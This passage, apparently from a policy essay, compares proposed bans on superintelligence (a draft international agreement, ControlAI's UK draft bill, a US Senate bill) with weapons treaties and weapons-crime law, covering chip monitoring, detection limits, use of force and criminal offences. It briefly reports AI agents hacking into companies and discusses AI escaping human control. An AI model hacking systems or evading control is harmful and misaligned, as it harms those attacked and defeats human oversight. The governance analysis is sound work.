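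The dispute also contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference, which members hold about every five years. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, the conference's president gave up on an eight-page final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The Americans insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. It was the third such failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and the president called it "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional quarrels. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, but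 members who cannot agree on a text are unlikely to agree on stronger inspections.

### What the draft agreement would monitor

Aaron Scher and three colleagues consulted these treaties when they wrote the draft agreement against superintelligence. They note that a precedent shows that a measure is politically possible, not that it works.

The core ban forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone else do so on their territory. For this ban, superintelligence means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, and if the ban depended on a developer's purpose, a company could say it was building something else. Under the draft, therefore, anyone who breaks its limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

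Under those limits, no one could train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would begin. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them.

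Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist could not easily break the rules. Members would have 120 days to list and gather their chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. The draft also restricts some research into better methods.

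| Provision in the draft | Model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only members may own large groups of AI chips, under supervision | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No country keeps the forbidden technology |
| Cameras, sensors and resident inspectors | IAEA inspections | Inspectors check what the equipment is doing as well as where it is |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | The United States and China must both agree to each one |
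| Five days to answer an accusation | Chemical Weapons Convention | The convention allows ten |
| No interference with spy satellites | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Little |

The change to challenge inspections is a mistake. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also run its own intelligence effort and receive all the monitoring data, which would help. But the two countries it matters most to inspect could still veto inspections, much as the Security Council veto protects permanent members from complaints about biological weapons.

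### Tracing chips and tracing uranium

Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI, like a bomb, requires heavy industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

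Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that a large data centre might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or handling Amazon's orders. He compared Miotti's reasoning to assuming that every speedboat off South America is running drugs. Kaplan is right that satellites cannot show what a computer is calculating. But the draft would put inspectors inside data centres, much as coast guards board speedboats to check them. Uranium enrichment is just as ambiguous, and the IAEA has monitored it for decades where governments let inspectors in.

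A swab from a wall can show inspectors how far a plant has enriched uranium, but a chip holds no comparable record of what it computed last month. Inspectors would have to monitor chips continuously or rerun a sample of the work the owner declared. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training a model currently needs much faster connections than using one. Scher and colleagues concede that chips able to securely report their own use might be two to five years away, and that until then owners would have to accept inspectors on site or switch the machines off.

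Detection also depends on a site's size. They think intelligence services could find a site with 10,000 top chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty with one below 100, although their rule starts at 16.

The more serious problem is that physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing needed to train a given AI keeps falling. The draft cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the draft's threshold for any monitoring. Miotti accepts that monitoring may become impossible within a few years. His comparison with uranium holds for the largest data centres today, but it gets weaker every year that research continues.

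### Whether the builder gains

A government that builds an atomic bomb can decide when to use it, and its enemies become more careful. But in the draft agreement, Scher and his colleagues describe the race to build superintelligence as "lose-lose" and the temptation to cheat as illusory, because they think the builder would lose control of it and die with everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have far less reason to cheat on a ban than a country that wants the bomb has to cheat on a nuclear treaty.

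But the same document says that an *aligned* superintelligence, one that did what its makers wanted, could give them unrivalled economic and military power. Building one is therefore lose-lose only for a government that doubts it can control the result, and people who run ambitious technical projects tend to think they can. Systems just short of superintelligence would also be useful to an army or an intelligence service, so each side would want to work as close to the limit as it could.

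Biological weapons are a better comparison for superintelligence than nuclear weapons are. A contagious germ can spread back to the country that released it, which is one reason the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union built them despite this danger, partly because its leaders believed the Americans were cheating. Without inspectors, neither side could reassure the other.

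Miotti points out that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too, and that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record is weak evidence for a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates only from 1970 and lets five countries keep their arsenals, and fear of retaliation explains much of their restraint. Four other countries have obtained nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

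### Banning something that does not exist

Governments can ban a technology before it exists, contrary to the subtitle of Kaplan's article, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Several countries banned reproductive cloning before anyone could do it. The draft cites a military example, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which governments agreed in 1995 before any army had fielded such weapons widely. It forbids using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently.

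The blinding laser protocol is a weaker precedent than it looks. Prototypes already existed, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale, so the negotiators knew what they were banning. The protocol also lets a country build and test a blinding laser, as long as it doesn't use or transfer it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their proposed ban must apply at an earlier stage, because somebody might create a superintelligence by accident.

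Kaplan makes a better argument later in the Persuasion article. He writes that no test separates a superintelligent system from today's, or dangerous research from harmless research, so an effective ban would have to stop all of it and withdraw the leading models from sale. The draft admits that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so it measures computing power instead of intelligence. Inspectors can check computing power, but a ban based on it would stop many models that could never threaten anyone and might miss a clever method that needed little computing. A ban is possible, contrary to Kaplan's claim, but he is right that it would be broad.

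### Force as a last resort

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, Article XII of the draft agreement would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone close to building superintelligence, including countries that never signed. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The precedents offered are the Stuxnet computer virus, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025.

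None of the three weapons treaties gives its members a right like this. Scher and his colleagues argue for stating the threat openly, because a government that knows its data centre will be bombed is less likely to build one. They base the right on self-defence under the UN Charter, though many lawyers think the Charter permits force only against an armed attack that has happened or is about to happen.

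Anyone who accepts that a machine could kill everyone will find it hard to rule out a limited air strike to stop it. Under the draft, a single government could decide that such a machine exists and act on evidence it considers credible, and the council would review the decision afterwards. Such a judgment can be wrong, as it was in 2003 when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

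Iran also suggests that bombing and inspection work against each other. The strikes damaged the known enrichment plants but left the IAEA knowing less about the uranium than before. Bombing a data centre would probably harm fewer people nearby than bombing a nuclear site, but the data centre's owners could already have copied the model elsewhere and would be unlikely to let inspectors look for copies. A threat to bomb the United States or China is hardly credible because both could respond with nuclear weapons, so force would be most usable against the countries least able to build a superintelligence.

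### How a ban would end

Finke, writing in July 2026, examined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other arms and environmental agreements. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most have a clause that lets a single member leave, often by declaring that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

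Weapons treaties have little need for terms on when a ban should end, because nobody expects anthrax bombs to become safe. The Statement on Superintelligence is unusual in setting conditions for lifting its prohibition. The draft agreement also describes how it could end. Among other conditions, it suggests that researchers should first build a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI. Its authors think this could take decades.

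Finke recommends a much shorter agreement, lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. These terms might persuade a nervous government to sign, but companies would spend the five years preparing to start again.

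He also points out that a condition that captures the real danger, such as scientists agreeing that AI is safe, is hard to verify, while one that everybody can verify, such as a date, doesn't measure safety. The Statement uses the first kind but doesn't specify who judges when scientists have reached a consensus, so a government eager to resume could appoint a panel that agreed with it.

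## Whether research itself can be made a crime

The biological and chemical weapons conventions require members to pass criminal laws that bind their citizens. The United States and Britain have done so, and both also punish private work on nuclear weapons. Because these statutes apply to individual scientists as well as governments, they are the nearest models for the crimes defined in the two superintelligence bills.

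### Weapons crimes in American and British law

| Weapon | United States | United Kingdom | Peaceful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Making or keeping a germ or toxin for use as a weapon: up to life. Holding a type or quantity with no peaceful justification: up to 10 years | Developing, making or keeping a germ or toxin with no peaceful justification: up to life | Legal |
| Chemical | Developing, making, owning or using a weapon: any number of years, or death or life if someone dies | Developing, making, owning or using a weapon: up to life | Legal |
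| Nuclear | Taking part in developing, making or owning a weapon: at least 25 years, up to life | Developing or making a weapon, or helping to: up to life | No exemption for building a bomb |

Both countries copied the treaties' purpose test for germs and chemicals, so peaceful research is legal, although a scientist may need a permit to keep a dangerous germ.

The law is stricter for nuclear weapons. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime to build a nuclear explosive even if nobody means to use it as a weapon, so an engineer who built one to dig a canal could go to prison for life. The Act also covers anyone who makes it easier for others to build a bomb and has reason to believe their actions have that effect. Only the government can authorise the work.

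Congress treated smallpox in much the same way in 2004. Anyone in the United States who makes or possesses the virus without authority from the health secretary faces at least 25 years in prison, even if the aim was a vaccine. This is the clearest American example of a law that bans research whatever its purpose. Defining what was banned proved difficult, even for a known virus. The statute also covers any derivative that shares more than 85 per cent of the virus's gene sequence, and virologists soon noticed that this might include vaccinia, the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. A 2008 Justice Department opinion limited the ban to smallpox and viruses made from it.

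### Who has gone to prison

The few people convicted under these laws have mostly been poisoners or would-be poisoners. In 2015 a British court jailed Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, for eight years for trying to buy ricin online from a seller who was an FBI agent. He said he had only been curious. A jury can disbelieve such a claim, so a purpose test doesn't protect everyone who says their motive was innocent.

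In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist. Bond's husband had made her best friend pregnant, and Bond spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend burned her thumb, and Bond received six years in prison. Her conduct fitted the statute's wording, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". Justice Scalia agreed with the result, but he thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional as applied to her.

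American judges might also read a broadly worded AI law narrowly. That would help a student whose small program technically met the definition more than it would help a large company, because the Court's main concern in Bond was that the federal government had taken over a local assault case.

Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, is the best-known example of an actual researcher being prosecuted. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. He then signed a statement for the FBI saying he had accidentally destroyed them, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges, none for a weapons crime, and the jury convicted him on 47. Most of these concerned drug company payments he had hidden from the university, and three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. The jury acquitted him of lying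 to the FBI. He received two years in prison.

Prosecutors in this case relied on ordinary rules around the science, as they did in convicting He Jiankui of practicing medicine without a license. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the Attorney General that this case could drive scientists away from work on dangerous germs. A superintelligence law with long sentences might discourage honest AI researchers too, including those who work on safety.

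### Nuclear secrets and free speech

The United States has also restricted nuclear knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, unless officials have declassified it, the design of a nuclear weapon is secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years, or for up to life if they intended that result.

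In March 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction because he feared that wrongly refusing one could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine then published the article. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, so the case is weak authority for a ban on publishing AI research. It also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once outsiders can work it out.

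American free-speech law protects a scientific paper far more than it protects an experiment. The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment covers laboratory work as such, and training a large model in a data center looks more like running a factory than publishing. A ban on training would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Software is a harder case because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, though the government may still regulate it for a good enough reason. Federal law also punishes teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with up to 20 years in prison, but only if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

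The draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues would limit computing power and also have members prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A mathematician could break that rule using only a whiteboard, by finding a much cheaper way to train a model. An American court would probably let the government stop her from running the method on thousands of chips, but it would be much more reluctant to let the government stop her from publishing it.

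### The British draft

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. ControlAI had completed a version by May 2026, months before Alex Sobel presented the bill. An MP can present a Ten Minute Rule bill with little more than a title and settle the clauses later, so Parliament's version may differ from the draft.

ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to intentionally do work designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, or to do work with reckless disregard for the risk of either. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

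Facilitating includes work designed to materially improve an AI system's ability to do any of four things without meaningful human direction: break into computers, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as weapons. Someone accused of intentional development cannot defend the work by showing that it was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A security firm that trains an AI to find and exploit weaknesses in its clients' software so that the clients can fix them is deliberately improving one of these abilities, and the draft rules out its best defence, that the work was meant to bring benefits.

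Recklessness would be easier to prove than in most criminal cases. If someone's work led to a material improvement in one of the four skills, the court would have to presume a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person failed to consider the risk properly or took it when a reasonable expert would not have. But general training often improves several abilities at once, so a company that trains a model to program better could easily make it better at hacking too.

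The draft gives some protection to people who make honest mistakes. The Home Secretary would have to set up a scheme for companies that report accidents and can show that they took precautions. Individuals would have a defence if they did not intend the forbidden work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would also have to explain to Parliament why the required precautions go no further than the risks justify, but this duty does not extend to the main offence.

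After a conviction, the court would have to order the destruction of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs in order to run. The order would also cover training data, code, hardware, research records and every backup. A judge could exempt items needed as evidence, but not items wanted for safety research. Unlike a destroyed stock of nerve gas, the model might survive, because a copy of its weights could remain on a computer abroad.

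The draft is stricter than British nuclear law in one respect. Under nuclear law, the government can authorise scientists to work on a nuclear weapon, but the draft binds the Crown and has no provision for licensing anyone to develop superintelligence.

### The American bill

The American bill mainly targets systems with the precursor traits it lists, rather than particular kinds of work. Reason counts six traits, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. As in the British draft, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations.

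Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases". The summary by Sanders and Casar also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Casar was wrong to equate his bill's 20-year maximum sentence with the penalty for building a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for doing so without authority. Twenty years is instead the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The British draft's life sentence is closer to what Britain and the United States impose for building nuclear weapons.

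Reason's best evidence that the bill would outlaw AI already in use is a September press release in which the sponsors claimed that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

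A defence lawyer could reply that a press release is not a statute and that judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. "Automate" might mean doing all of AI research without people. The *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so on that reading today's models would not qualify. Reason is right at least about the hacking trait, which is much harder to dispute, since the sponsors introduced the bill partly because AI agents had hacked into other companies.

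Some supporters may not regard this as a flaw. If a model that can break into a company without instructions is already too dangerous, a law should cover it. But the sponsors would then be banning existing products, and they should defend the bill as such a ban. Their summary describes a milder approach, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from a system. A law that gave companies time to remove a listed trait before prosecution would answer much of Reason's objection.

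### Ball's objections and Tegmark's reply

Dean Ball and Max Tegmark debated a ban in late 2025 in the Cognitive Revolution podcast *Superintelligence*. Ball doubted that anyone could define superintelligence in a statute without banning useful systems too. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science, and outperformed every human lawyer and programmer without endangering anyone. He thought that in practice a legislature would allow the next generation of models and ban the one after that because it sounded frightening.

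ControlAI's definition partly avoids this problem. Ball's imagined system would qualify as superintelligence in Britain only if it could also defeat the police, the army or another arm of the state, though the broader American definition might well cover it. Ball also said the system would be accelerating AI research. That alone could bring it under the American list of traits, and its makers would break the British rules if they let it direct the research.

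Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. A company with a powerful system would have to satisfy independent experts that it would not help terrorists make bioweapons or escape human control, much as a drug company has to satisfy the FDA. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said regulators responded by making companies test for every kind of side effect, rather than by banning drugs that cause missing limbs. He wrongly claimed that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The true figure is about 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. The real history supports his argument better than his version does, because it shows that requiring approval before sale can prevent harm.

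Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators check that parts such as turbine blades meet detailed technical standards, and don't make a manufacturer prove that its plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that regulators also want to know how many hours a plane flies on average between failures. Engineers can measure this because planes fly many times and a single crash doesn't kill everyone. Nobody could collect such figures for a system whose first failure might be catastrophic. If no company could meet the standard, Tegmark's proposal would amount to a ban, which he may well intend.

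Tegmark's approach still requires a definition, since a regulator has to know which companies must apply. The American bill uses computing power to decide this. Stan reports that once the pause ends, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. The bill therefore combines the ban with a licensing system roughly like the one Tegmark describes.

Ball also objected that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. If the law allowed only an approved group to do so, he feared, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Smallpox research works in much this way, since only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to hold stocks of the virus. The British draft avoids the monopoly by giving nobody permission,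 but this strengthens Ball's point about safety, because scientists would have to reach the consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for by studying weaker systems. Supporters of a ban can reply that no responsible scientist would run a test that might kill everyone if it failed.

### One company under five rules

Suppose that a company wants a better customer-service assistant. It gives an AI system a budget and lets it choose research questions, design training methods and run experiments on new models. The staff read a report once a week. Companies already do something like this with part of their work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

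| Rule | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test, as for germs | Whether the work has a peaceful justification | Legal |
| Ban on the last step, as in most cloning laws | Whether the company releases a forbidden system | Legal so far |
| Draft agreement | Computing power used, and whether the research advances towards superintelligence | Illegal if the AI finds much better training methods |
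| British draft | Whether a person approved each stage beforehand | Illegal |
| American bill | What the system is able to do | Illegal if it can automate or greatly accelerate AI research |

Under a purpose test, the company has an easy defence because customer service is a peaceful purpose. A prosecutor could use the part of the test that concerns quantity and argue that customer service doesn't require so much automated research, just as testing a vaccine doesn't require a tank of anthrax. But there is no accepted amount of AI research for a chatbot, whereas vaccine makers know roughly how much anthrax they need.

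The ControlAI draft covers automated AI research in a separate offence, which also carries a life sentence. The prosecution would have to prove that the company intentionally pursued AI research by systems acting with "material autonomy", but not that anyone wanted superintelligence. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage, so a weekly report after the fact would not be enough.

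The company could stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage in advance, and the draft does not require the employee to understand the plan. The draft's definition of the four dangerous skills discounts human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for automated research. An engineer who clicked "approve" forty times a day without understanding the plan might therefore keep the whole project legal. Parliament could close this gap by applying the same wording to automated research.

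Under the American bill, the engineer's approval would make no difference. A company would break the law by possessing a system that can automate AI research, even if it switched the research off and used the system only to answer customers.

A purpose test works for germs because someone who produces anthrax in bulk nearly always wants a weapon. In the example, everyone involved wants a better chatbot and the danger comes from what the AI might build, so a rule about purpose would not cover it. ControlAI therefore has good reason to regulate the activity instead, as American law does with smallpox. But hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to make smallpox when Congress banned it, whereas automated research is already part of ordinary business at the leading AI companies.
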